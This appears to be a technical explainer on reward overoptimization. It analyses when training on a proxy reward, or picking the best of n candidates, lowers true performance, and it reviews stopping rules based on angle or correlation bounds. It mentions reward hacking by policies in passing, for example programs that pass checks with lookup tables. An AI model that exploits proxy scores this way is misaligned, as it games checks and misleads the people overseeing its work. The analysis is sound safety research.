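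Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. A policy that always tries to move on takes 102 steps per cycle on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible result. The worst policy stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per step.

Suppose that the proxy gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Under the proxy, staying in that state earns 1 per step, while completing cycles earns 21/102, or about 0.21. The best policy under the proxy is therefore the worst under the true reward, even though the angle between the two rewards is only about 5°.

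The polytope here is a very flat triangle, because no policy can visit the goal often. The normal to its long upper wall is only 2° from the proxy, and the true reward is 5° away on the same side, so t is greater than f. Starting from the middle of the triangle, steepest ascent would raise the true average from −0.27 to −0.20 and then lower it to −1. An error of 2 is large compared with the difference between the best and worst possible policies, which is only about 1.2 per step, even though it is small compared with a reward of 20.

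Marklund and colleagues argue that common methods of learning rewards from human choices produce this kind of error. People often choose an intermediate step because of what it leads to. A learning method that assumes they chose the step for its own sake gives it a reward of its own. In the paper's model of human choice, with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the learned reward for each state equals the state's long-run value plus a constant. Optimizing this reward in the three-state example again leads to the worst policy.

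### How far the picture applies to large neural policies

Part of the account applies exactly to language models. If each prompt is a state and each complete response is an action, a model's average true score is still a linear function of how often it gives each response. But the polytope has too many corners to list. Even in their small environments, Karwowski and colleagues found the exact steepest-ascent calculation infeasible, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. They used their two training methods as approximations.

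**The path is curved.** A language model normally gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, so it never touches a wall of the polytope. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how trust-region methods, which limit how far each update can move the policy, behave as the steps become very small. They follow a smooth curve through the inside of the polytope instead of straight segments along its walls.

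In the example with three responses, a policy following such a curve gives each response a probability proportional to exp(β × proxy score), where β grows during training. The true value peaks at 0.60, compared with 0.67 under steepest ascent, and then falls smoothly towards 0.40, with no sharp bend at the peak. At the peak, 5% of questions still get no answer, so true performance can start to fall before the policy reaches a wall.

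Other training methods take different routes. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) studied a related shape, the set of long-run values that policies can achieve from each state. Ordinary policy gradient, which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its return, moved from corner to corner of this shape instead of taking the shortest path. Adding a bonus for randomness kept it away from the boundary.

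**Correlation can explain the turn without the walls.** Along the smooth curve in the example, the true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true value over the current policy's responses. Their correlation is 0.68 at the start, reaches zero at the turning point and then approaches −1. The correlation changes, even though the two rewards stay fixed, because the policy stops giving the responses on which they agree.

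*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) derives a similar condition for training language models. A small gradient step on the proxy raises the true reward if the gradients of the two rewards point less than 90° apart. When the gradients are unavailable, the paper suggests scoring each response with both the proxy and an expert model, then measuring how far each score is above or below the policy's average score on that prompt from the same scorer. If the product of these two differences is positive on average, it predicts improvement. This check applies only to the current policy and needs expert scores for that policy's responses.

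Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that the proxy stopped correlating with the true reward in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars influenced the flow of human drivers. The proxy was average speed, and the true objective was to reduce total commuting time. Under a policy modelled on human driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. After the policy was optimized for the proxy, that relationship broke down and the true reward was lower than under the original policy. The same happened in the other three settings. These before-and-after comparisons don't show where true performance peaked or whether it rose first.

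Correlation under the starting policy also differs from the angle because the angle counts every state-action pair, including ones that the starting policy never reaches. For example, the number of dead rats is a good measure of pest control until a bounty leads people to breed rats for the money. The angle between this proxy and the true reward may be large, but data from before the bounty would not show it.

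Laidlaw and colleagues estimate how far a neural policy has moved in occupancy space by training a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to distinguish the current policy's behaviour from the starting policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same approach, and its theoretical guarantees include a term for the discriminator's error.

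**Rare responses matter less in gradient training.** *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient with a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified model of the policy. In this setting, a response influences training in proportion to its current probability. If the proxy is wrong only about responses that are improbable enough at the start, training on it produces nearly the same policy as training on the true reward for a fixed length of time. The maximum initial probability for which this holds shrinks exponentially as that time grows.

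The polytope picture leaves out this protection. If a rare, worthless response has the highest proxy score, it is the proxy's best corner, and steepest ascent leads there. Policy gradient, however, might not get near it within the training budget. Best-of-n offers much less protection because a large enough set of candidates will include the rare response, as with the lookup table in the coding example.

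Shang and colleagues also prove that some proxy errors help. A mediocre response can gain so much probability that training stalls around it for an arbitrarily long time. Training on a proxy that wrongly gives this response a low score can therefore raise true performance faster than training on the true reward. They developed measures of reward-model accuracy that account for how much each ranking error harms training. These measures usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

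**A network may not reach every part of the polytope.** The architecture, the starting policy and the training budget all limit which policies training can produce. Wahi shows that if the proxy's possible error is bounded at each distance from the starting policy, limiting that distance also limits how much the proxy can overestimate. Wahi also shows that a larger limit doesn't have to produce a larger error, because the policies training can reach may lie outside the regions where the proxy is wrong. The relevant boundaries are then those of the reachable set, which may be curved and which nobody has mapped for a large model.

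The 256-token limit in Sahoo and Shenk's legal-reasoning experiment acted somewhat like a wall, but the true reward stayed near zero throughout training while the proxy rose. In geometric terms, the proxy was almost at right angles to the true reward from the beginning, so optimizing the proxy could do little to improve the true reward, even before the policy reached the limit.

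## When does choosing the best of many candidates start to do harm?

Best-of-n draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and gives the user the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, that output comes from an ever smaller, higher-scoring share of what the policy can produce. Extra candidates start to do harm when this narrowing lowers the average true value of the chosen output.

Take one request and rank everything the starting policy could produce by proxy score. Let u be an output's percentile in this ranking, written as a number from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average true value of the outputs at percentile u. The winner of n draws lands at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, as the first section showed, so its expected true value is

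V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du,

with u running from 0 to 1. Khalaf and colleagues and Gui and colleagues both build on this identity. It assumes that no two outputs tie, but it also works with random tie-breaking if every output in a tied group gets the group's average value. In the coding example, Q is 0 for the bottom 60% of programs, 0.8 for the next 39%, and 0 for the lookup tables in the top 1%. The integral then gives 0.8 × (0.99ⁿ − 0.60ⁿ), the same formula as before. For a set of requests, averaging their Q curves gives the average V(n).

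Any rescaling of the proxy that keeps the outputs in the same order leaves Q and the turning point unchanged, because only the ranking matters. The constant overstatement in Wahi's example is the simplest case.

### A defect that only a large n exposes

Suppose that Q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. For most of the range the second term is negligible, so a higher proxy score means a better output. Q reaches 0.945 at about the 95th percentile and then bends down, to 0.62 at the 99th percentile and 0 at the very top. The integral gives

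V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100).

| Candidates compared (n) | Winner's average percentile | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 75 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 91 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 97 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.09 |

The turning point is n = 10, and by n = 100 the user would do exactly as well with a single random draw. Yet the defect barely shows in ordinary outputs. If Q(u) were u, a random draw would be worth 0.50 instead of 0.49, while the best of 1,000 would be worth 0.999 instead of 0.09. An accuracy test that averages over all outputs could easily miss such a defect.

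As n grows, V(n) approaches the value of Q at the very top. If true value is bounded, this limit is finite, so the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues fitted can't hold at arbitrarily large n, because it falls without bound.

To see why the peak comes where it does, suppose that n candidates are already in hand and one more arrives. It changes the result only if it beats the current leader, and the expected true value then changes by the difference in Q between their two percentiles. The new candidate jumps over percentile u if all n earlier candidates are below u, which has probability uⁿ, and the new one is above it, which has probability 1 − u. Adding up these changes gives

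V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) · Q′(u) du,

where Q′(u) is the slope of Q. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the next candidate mainly tests the slope of Q near that percentile. If Q bends down at percentile u, this gives a rough estimate of the turning point, n = u/(1 − u).

In the example, the estimate is 21, twice the true figure. Q falls much more steeply than it rose, and at n = 10 about 37% of winners are already past the bend. The losses therefore outweigh the gains sooner than estimated.

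For the same reason, a V(n) curve that rises throughout the tested range can't rule out a later fall. However many candidates a test compares, there could be a defect in a still smaller share of outputs at the top. Gui and colleagues show that if two proxies have the same Q except in the top share δ of outputs, their V(n) curves can differ by at most n·δ times the range of possible true values. A defect that affects only the top 1 in 10,000 outputs can therefore change the result by at most 1% of that range at n = 100. At n = 10,000 it can change the result by up to 63%, using the exact bound of 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which is tighter than n·δ.

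### How many turns the curve can have

A stopping rule that looks for the first peak works only if there is no better one later. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would guarantee this. For best-of-n and some related selection methods, they conclude that the expected true value either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turn, for any bounded true reward. The slope of Q at its two ends then determines which of the four shapes from the first section occurs:

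| Q at the lowest scores | Q at the highest scores | Predicted curve as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| rising | rising | steady improvement |
| rising | falling | rise, then fall ("reward hacking") |
| falling | rising | fall, then rise ("reward grokking") |
| falling | falling | immediate decline |

The theorem is too general as stated. One counterexample is Q(u) = 1 + u − 2u¹⁰ + 2u¹⁰⁰⁰, which stays between 0 and 2 and rises at both ends. According to the table, V(n) should improve steadily, but it goes from 1.32 at n = 1 to 1.34 at n = 2, falls to 0.35 at n = 100, recovers to 1.02 at n = 1,000 and then approaches 2. The proof relies on a result about averages of a fixed function, but the function it averages changes with n.

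Gui and colleagues later proved that V(n) can't have more turns than Q, so the conclusion does hold when Q turns at most once. If Q never falls, extra candidates never lower the expected true value. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) has at most one peak.

The single-peak case has a short proof. Suppose Q rises up to some percentile and falls above it. The expected change from one more candidate is then the sum of gains from below that percentile and losses from above it. By the formula for V(n + 1) − V(n), increasing n by one multiplies the contribution at each percentile u by u, so the gains shrink proportionally more than the losses because they come from lower percentiles. Once an extra candidate does harm, every later one does too, so an operator who knew V(n) could safely stop at the first n where it no longer rises.

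The proof for any number of turns resembles Descartes' rule of signs, under which a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as sign changes in its coefficients.

Under best-of-n, V can also have fewer turns than Q. If Q(u) = u − u², Q rises until the median and then falls. But V(n) = n/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is 0.167 at both n = 1 and n = 2 and then declines, so extra candidates never help, even though the proxy ranks the lower half of outputs correctly.

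If a proxy can only pass or fail an output, Q has two levels, one for rejected outputs and one for accepted ones. If accepted outputs are better on average, Q never falls, so success rises towards the ceiling described in the first section. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* bounds how soon this ceiling matters. If the checker accepts wrong candidates with average probability f, success is at most n·f lower than with a checker that never does. With f = 0.1% and n = 20, the loss is at most 2 percentage points.

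Q can have several turning points when an operator pools different kinds of request. Suppose Q peaks at a low percentile on easy requests and near the top on hard ones. The average of the two curves can rise, fall and rise again, even though each has a single peak. In that case, Gui and colleagues recommend examining each group separately.

### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

Whether Q starts to fall depends on the true value of outputs with extremely high proxy scores. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an error independent of it. Suppose also that half of the outputs are correct, with a true value of 1, and the rest are wrong, with a true value of 0.

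An output that scores 10 is then either a correct one with an error of 9 or a wrong one with an error of 10. The chance that it is correct depends on how much more common an error of 9 is than an error of 10. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as common. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor for each extra unit, it is 2.7 times as common at a scale of 1. Student's t-distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, especially when it has few degrees of freedom. With three degrees of freedom, an error of 9 is 1.5 times as common as an error of 10.

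The chance that an output is correct, given its score, is:

| Proxy score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 73% | 51% |

Scores above 10 almost never occur with the Gaussian error, but about one output in 800 scores above 10 with the Student's t error. When n is large, selecting the best of n outputs therefore picks one of these, and most of its score comes from error.

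Gui and colleagues prove the general version for a bounded true value R and an error independent of R. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the upper tail.

- **λ grows without limit**, as with Gaussian errors. The expected true value of the winner approaches the best possible value.
- **λ settles at a positive constant**, as with Laplace errors. The expected true value levels off at E[R·exp(λR)]/E[exp(λR)], where E is the average over the starting policy's outputs. This is better than a random draw but worse than the best possible value.
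- **λ shrinks to zero**, as with Student's t and other heavy-tailed errors. The expected true value returns to that of a random draw. If any n beats a random draw, there must therefore be a turning point.

They also found that, with independent errors, Q never decreases for every distribution of true value if and only if the logarithm of the error's density never curves upwards. Gaussian and Laplace errors satisfy this condition.

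In the half-correct example with Student's t errors, the best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes the best n, although it changes the height of the peak. The rough estimate from the slope of Q gives 4, 11 and 26.

With Gaussian errors, adding candidates always improves the result, but further gains require far more candidates. The share of wrong winners falls roughly as exp(−√(2 log n)/σ), where n is the number of candidates and σ is the error's standard deviation. This is slower than any power of n, so an operator may want to stop long before reaching the best possible value.

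Gui and colleagues checked the theory by simulation. They drew true values uniformly from a fixed range and tested nine kinds of error at six levels of correlation between proxy and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each combination, they simulated 20,000 sets of up to 512 candidates. One kind of error, multiplicative error, depends on the true value, so the theory for independent errors does not cover it.

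None of the Gaussian or Laplace combinations showed a statistically supported fall in true value. Student's t errors with up to six degrees of freedom produced a fall at every level of correlation, including 0.95. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced none, but this doesn't contradict the theory. The expected true value returns to average at a rate of n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, so a fall with ν = 30 would come at a much larger n.

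A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true values.

Both assumptions matter. If true value is unbounded, the outcome depends on its tail as well as the error's. When Gui and colleagues drew true values from a normal distribution instead, the number of combinations with a fall dropped from 24 of 54 to 17.

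The assumption that all errors are of one kind is also strong. Suppose a proxy normally has small Gaussian errors, but a quirk gives one output in 100,000 a heavy-tailed error. As the number of candidates n grows, those rare errors eventually supply nearly all of the highest scores, so the expected true value still returns to average. But at n = 100, they can lower the expected result by at most 0.1% of the range of true values. An operator who fitted a distribution to typical errors would conclude that more candidates always help, and would be right for every n that most services could practically use.

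### When bad outputs have the largest errors

If the proxy's errors are independent of the true value, the expected true value of the top-scoring candidate can fall to that of a random draw, but no lower. It can fall much lower if the errors depend on the true value, even when they are Gaussian.

Suppose that outputs with true value r have errors with standard deviation σ(r). At an extreme score s, the logarithm of their density is roughly −s²/(2σ(r)²). Apart from its effect on σ(r), r appears only in a smaller term that grows in proportion to s. At high enough scores, the outputs with the largest σ(r) therefore outnumber all others. As n grows, best-of-n eventually returns these outputs, whether they are the best or the worst.

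Gui and colleagues simulated proxy errors that were larger for worse outputs. When the correlation between proxy and true value was 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, the expected true value of the chosen output peaked at n = 4, 6, 12 or 32 candidates, respectively, and then fell. At a correlation of 0.5, it ended below that of a random draw. At 0.8, the proxy's rank accuracy was 83%, so a proxy can rank outputs well overall and still do badly at the top of its ranking. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, no fall appeared up to n = 512.

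### The crossover formula

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives a simple formula for problems where each answer is either correct or wrong. The paper treats best-of-n as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

Adding a second candidate helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, because the choice between two candidates affects success only when one is correct and the other is wrong. With many candidates, the result depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers. Success can therefore rise and then fall as candidates are added if correct answers usually score higher but wrong answers have the heavier upper tail.

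Suppose that both kinds of score are normally distributed. Correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The rise and fall occurs when μ_c is greater than μ_w and σ_w is greater than σ_c. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above its mean, so the two highest scores are about equal when

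μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives

n = exp(gap² / (2 × spread difference²)),

where the gap is μ_c − μ_w and the spread difference is σ_w − σ_c. With a gap of 1, the formula gives about 7 when the spread difference is 0.5 and about 3,000 when it is 0.25.

Yano and colleagues describe this as the scale at which wrong answers catch up, and not as the exact n that maximizes success. The difference can be large. Here are the exact results when half of the answers are correct and σ_w is 1:

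| Spread difference | Crossover formula | True turning point | Success at the turning point | Success at the formula's n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 3,000 | about 30 | 80% | 67% |

The main reason is that success peaks well before the crossover. It starts to fall while correct answers are still ahead. At a true crossover, correct answers have lost their entire lead and win only about half of the races.

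The formula does not estimate the crossover accurately either. With 3,000 candidates, there are about 1,500 of each kind, and the highest score in each group is typically 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, not the 4 used in the formula. The typical highest scores become equal at about 60 candidates in the first case and about 44,000 in the second. In both cases, the formula's answer falls between the turning point and the real crossover, so it is useful only as an indication of scale.

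The quantile account gives a closer estimate under the same assumptions. Correct answers are most common, relative to wrong ones, at a score of

μ_w + gap × σ_w² / (σ_w² − σ_c²),

so this is where Q bends down. In the two cases above, the top 17% and the top 2.7% of candidates score higher than this, and the rough estimate u/(1 − u) gives turning points of 5 and 36. This estimate also reflects how many answers are correct. If only 5% are, it rises from 36 to about 77 in the second case, while the crossover formula still gives 3,000.

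Either calculation requires the mean and spread of the scores for correct and wrong answers separately. An operator can measure these with true labels or, as Yano and colleagues propose, guess them from the shape of the distribution of unlabelled scores, which requires further assumptions.

Both calculations are very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the difference is only 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10²¹ candidates, and Q bends down only within the top millionth of scores. A proxy can therefore meet the conditions for an eventual fall with no practical risk of one.

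### How often extra candidates do harm

Real reward models often seem to meet those conditions. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average in 89% of the cases they examined. In most settings the scores of wrong answers also varied more, although one reward model was an exception.

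Success appears to fall much less often at ordinary values of n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five public benchmarks, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct more often than the average response. The six exceptions were all on the same programming benchmark. With one of those six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, success peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, any selection did harm, and best-of-32 was 8 to 17 points worse than a random draw. The evidence of a fall was weaker for the remaining two.

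In a separate experiment with 256 answers per mathematics problem, success showed no statistically supported fall when the reward models were given both the question and the answer. When one of the models was given only the answer, success peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell by 6 points. The missing question was probably not the whole cause, since there was no clear fall when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format. Showing the answer alone had also changed that format, so the reward model was scoring an unfamiliar kind of input.

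The 65 combinations used reward models and language models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rate may not apply to current ones. The results do show that the danger depends on which language model writes the candidates. The eighth of programs that Eurus scored highest had a success rate 13 points above average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, but 13 points below average when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them. An n that is safe with one language model may therefore be harmful with another, even if the proxy and the tasks stay the same.

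The wrong programs with the highest scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid code, define the required function and include documentation. A reward model could easily treat these features as signs of correctness, but the comparison doesn't show that they caused the high scores.

The robot experiments in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* show how selection picks out a proxy's errors. The proxy was a simulator with deliberate prediction errors. At each decision, the researchers took a saved set of 75 candidate actions and chose the most promising one that the simulator predicted to be safe. This rule chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with only the first five candidates, and in 161 with all 75. A larger set contains more unsafe actions that look safe, and the simulator's predictions can't filter them out.

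The theorem about Gaussian errors doesn't apply to this comparison, because the Gaussian noise was in the predicted positions of objects, not in the score. The score counts predicted safety violations and gives a bonus for completing the task, so a small error in position can change it abruptly, and some actions are more sensitive to this than others. On one task with this noise, handing over a soda can, success fell from five attempts out of ten at n = 5 to one out of ten at n = 75.

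Averages over tasks can hide such falls. Across all 60 robot tasks and three kinds of simulator error, raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of attempts that succeeded without a safety violation from 43.8% to 47.0%. With a perfect simulator, it would have reached 49.8%. But in one group of tasks involving simulated human hands, this share fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75 when the simulator exaggerated the arm's response to commands. Each of these two figures comes from 50 attempts, so the fall amounts to only six attempts and its size is uncertain.

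## Can a safe stopping point be computed before optimization begins?

An operator can set a safe limit in advance, but only by assuming something about how the proxy relates to the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues assume an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and derive a rule that stops training before any true reward within that angle starts to fall. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) instead derives a limit on optimization from the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data.

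### The angle rule

Let θ be an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. The rule is to stop before the first training step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy.

The distance is the straight line between the occupancy measures of the policies before and after the step. The proxy's length leaves out the part of the reward vector that doesn't affect how policies rank. An operator can work out the right-hand side before training starts, and the left-hand side requires no true labels. (The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so it would continue only while the gain is at or below the threshold. The theorem and its corollary have it the right way round.)

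The rule is based on a theorem about any two policies, A and B. A scores higher than B under some true reward within θ of the proxy exactly when moving from A to B gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the threshold.

By the earlier argument about angles, no reward within θ of the proxy can fall while the gain per unit is at or above the threshold. Below it, tilting the proxy by θ directly away from the direction of movement produces a reward that does fall. (Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for bounds up to 180°, but it holds only up to 90°. At 180° the true reward could be the exact opposite of the proxy, yet the threshold would be zero.)

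In the earlier example of a policy sliding along a wall of the polytope, the proxy had length 1. It rose by 1 per unit before the wall and by 0.34 per unit along it. The table shows what the rule does at the wall when the bound equals the actual angle.

| Bound θ | Threshold | Decision at the wall | True change per unit along the wall, same side as the normal | True change per unit along the wall, other side |
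|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | continue | +0.17 | +0.50 |
| 30° | 0.50 | stop | −0.17 | +0.77 |

With a bound of 30°, the rule stops whichever side of the proxy the true reward is on. Stopping is right if that is the same side as the wall's normal, but otherwise it gives up most of the available improvement.

The same thing can happen in the example with three responses, where a polished guess, a checked answer and no answer were worth 0.4, 1 and 0. The angle was about 47°, so the rule stops at the wall, with a true value of 0.67 instead of the 0.40 that full training would reach. But if the responses were really worth 1.05, 0.19 and 0.16, the angle would still be about 47° and the true value at the wall would still be 0.67, while full training would raise the true value to 1.05.

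The rule also works on the smooth path that avoids the walls. With the original values and the exact angle, it stops that path at its peak of 0.60.

### What the rule guarantees

Under steepest ascent, the proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases, so once it drops below the threshold it stays there. No step before the stop therefore lowers the return under any permitted reward, so no earlier point is better under any of them. Every later step lowers the return under at least one permitted reward, which makes the rule's stopping point the last one on the path that is safe whichever permitted reward is the true one.

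If the gain per unit dips and then recovers, as it may with other training methods, the rule can stop optimization too soon, but it still prevents a fall.

Karwowski and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the stopping point has the highest worst-case return of any policy on the path. This is true of steepest ascent in two dimensions but can fail in more. For true rewards of length 1, the improvement over the starting policy is at least

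cos θ × (movement along the proxy) − sin θ × (movement at right angles to it).

Suppose a policy starts with four equally likely responses, whose proxy scores are 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and θ is 30°. Steepest ascent eliminates the three worst responses in order of score, lowest first. The proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a share of the proxy's length, is 1 on the first stretch, 0.64 on the second and 0.496 on the last. The last value is below the threshold of 0.5, so the rule stops before that stretch, with a guaranteed improvement of 0.39. Continuing to the end of training would raise the guarantee to 0.41. The last stretch lowers some permitted rewards, but only ones that had already risen by more than 0.41.

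Karwowski and colleagues also propose maximizing a version of this guaranteed return over all policies, instead of following one training path and choosing where to stop.

### What the rule cost in tests

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same 30,400 simulated combinations of environment, proxy and training method in which they had measured how often the true reward falls. Numerical errors left 320 without a result. In the others, true return never fell before the stopping point.

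The researchers seem to have given the rule the exact angle in every run, so this confirms the proof more than it shows what an operator could achieve. A looser bound would also have prevented the fall, but it would have lost at least as much true reward.

That loss was already large. The table gives the percentage of true reward lost by stopping, with a range where the two training methods differed.

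| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path between the exits | 41% | 36–37% |
| Other grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Branching trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The average loss from stopping, over all runs, is about 26%. The loss was almost zero in half of the random processes but more than 71% in a quarter of the cliff runs. Some runs gained from stopping, by up to 62% in one grid.

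High losses are to be expected, since true return would not have fallen at all in about four-fifths of the runs. Even where it did fall, stopping at the rule's point often lost more return than the fall would have. In a line fitted to those runs, the loss is 39% when the fall is negligible and reaches zero only when the fall is about 0.21, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule when preventing a fall is essential and high performance matters less.

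### Where the angle would come from

If θ is smaller than the actual angle, the guarantee no longer holds, and true performance can fall as far as it would without the rule. In the three-state process that Marklund and colleagues designed, the angle between the rewards was about 5°, and the normal to the critical wall was 2° from the proxy. Setting θ to 5° stops training at the wall, where the true reward averages −0.20 per step, while setting it to 1° lets training continue to the worst possible policy, which averages −1. An operator would therefore have to know the angle to within a few degrees.

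If θ is too large, the rule stops earlier than necessary. At 90°, the largest useful value, steepest ascent stops at the first wall it meets.

The angle is closely related to a family of distances for comparing reward functions, introduced in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). These distances first remove differences that can't change how policies rank, such as a bonus for entering a state that is offset by a penalty for leaving it. They then scale both rewards to the same size and measure the remaining difference. *STARC* proves that this difference gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimizing one reward instead of the other.

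A reward model's accuracy on a test set does not determine a safe stopping point, because optimization moves the policy away from the behaviour in the test set.

Calculating one of these distances requires both the proxy and the true reward function, and an operator doesn't have the true one. Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate the angle. If the proxy comes from reward learning, the learning method and the amount of data may imply a bound on the angle. If experts can judge the true reward at some cost, the operator can estimate the angle directly from their judgments. Those judgments have to cover everything the system could do, because the angle gives equal weight to every state-action pair.

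An operator also has to estimate the occupancy measure. Sampling runs of the policy gives a noisy estimate, while solving a set of linear equations gives the exact measure if the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known. For neural policies, the discriminator networks that Laidlaw and colleagues use can estimate how far the policy has moved.

When Karwowski and colleagues summarized their paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that proxies usually fail because they stop working in new circumstances, rather than because they are slightly wrong everywhere. One of the researchers replied that the angle already accounts for this because it also includes unfamiliar behaviour, but conceded that the quantities in the rule are hard to approximate.

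Another commenter expected the rule to stop too early to be useful, and gave the example of an agent that gets points for moving right in a Mario game. Early training makes the agent more likely to reach the first pit and fall in, so a reward for falling into pits would initially rise with the proxy. To avoid any later decrease in that reward, the rule would have to stop training before the agent learned to jump. A third commenter replied that a tight enough bound on the angle excludes such perverse rewards, but had no confidence in any existing way of getting such a bound.

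The problem is worse for language models. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of 1,000 responses to a prompt, out of a million possible ones, and the proxy varies as much among the 1,000 as among the million. Training that only shifts probability among those 1,000 responses can gain at most √(1,000/1,000,000), or 3.2%, of the proxy's length per unit of movement. The rule would allow such training to begin only if θ were below 1.8°. Language models have far more than a million possible responses, so θ would have to be far smaller.

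The actual angle might also be tiny, because a proxy and an expert can agree that most possible strings of text are worthless. A commenter pointed out that two rewards can be almost perfectly aligned because they agree on a vast number of improbable states, even if they disagree on the few likely ones. The operator would then have to distinguish between two very small angles.

A bound on the angle provides a lot of information about the true reward. In d dimensions, only about one direction in 2ᵈ lies within 30° of a given direction, so knowing that the true reward is one of them provides roughly d bits of information. The largest random processes in the tests had 1,536 dimensions.

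*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also measures in bits how much information a proxy conveys about the true reward. In its model, unless the number of bits is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy does worse than one that acts on no information. But for any number of bits, some proxy improves performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A proxy that conveys less information about the true reward can therefore be enough for a less capable agent.

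### Replacing the angle with a correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues measure agreement only on what the starting policy already does. Their measure is the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward across the state-action pairs that the starting policy visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a guarantee from it:

true gain ≥ r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

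P is the increase in the average proxy score over the starting policy. Both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under that policy. χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. It is the squared relative change in the frequency of each state-action pair, averaged over the starting policy's behaviour.

This is the earlier formula for guaranteed improvement, in a geometry that weights each state-action pair by how often the starting policy visits it. The correlation r replaces cos θ, P is the movement along the proxy, and √(χ² − P²) is the movement perpendicular to it.

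For best-of-n on a single prompt, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) when no two outputs tie. An operator who knows r and the distribution of proxy scores can therefore find the n with the best guarantee before drawing the candidates. The table is for normally distributed proxy scores. Its last column gives the turning points that Gui and colleagues found in simulations where worse outputs had larger errors.

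| Correlation r | n with the best guarantee | Guaranteed gain (standard deviations) | Turning point in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.18 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.39 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.54 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.80 | none up to 512 |

The comparison is loose because proxy scores in the simulations weren't exactly normal, but it shows how cautious the guarantee is. The guarantee has to cover every pattern of error compatible with the correlation, including bad outputs concentrated at the very top of the ranking. At r = 0.7, it doesn't ensure any improvement from n = 12 onwards.

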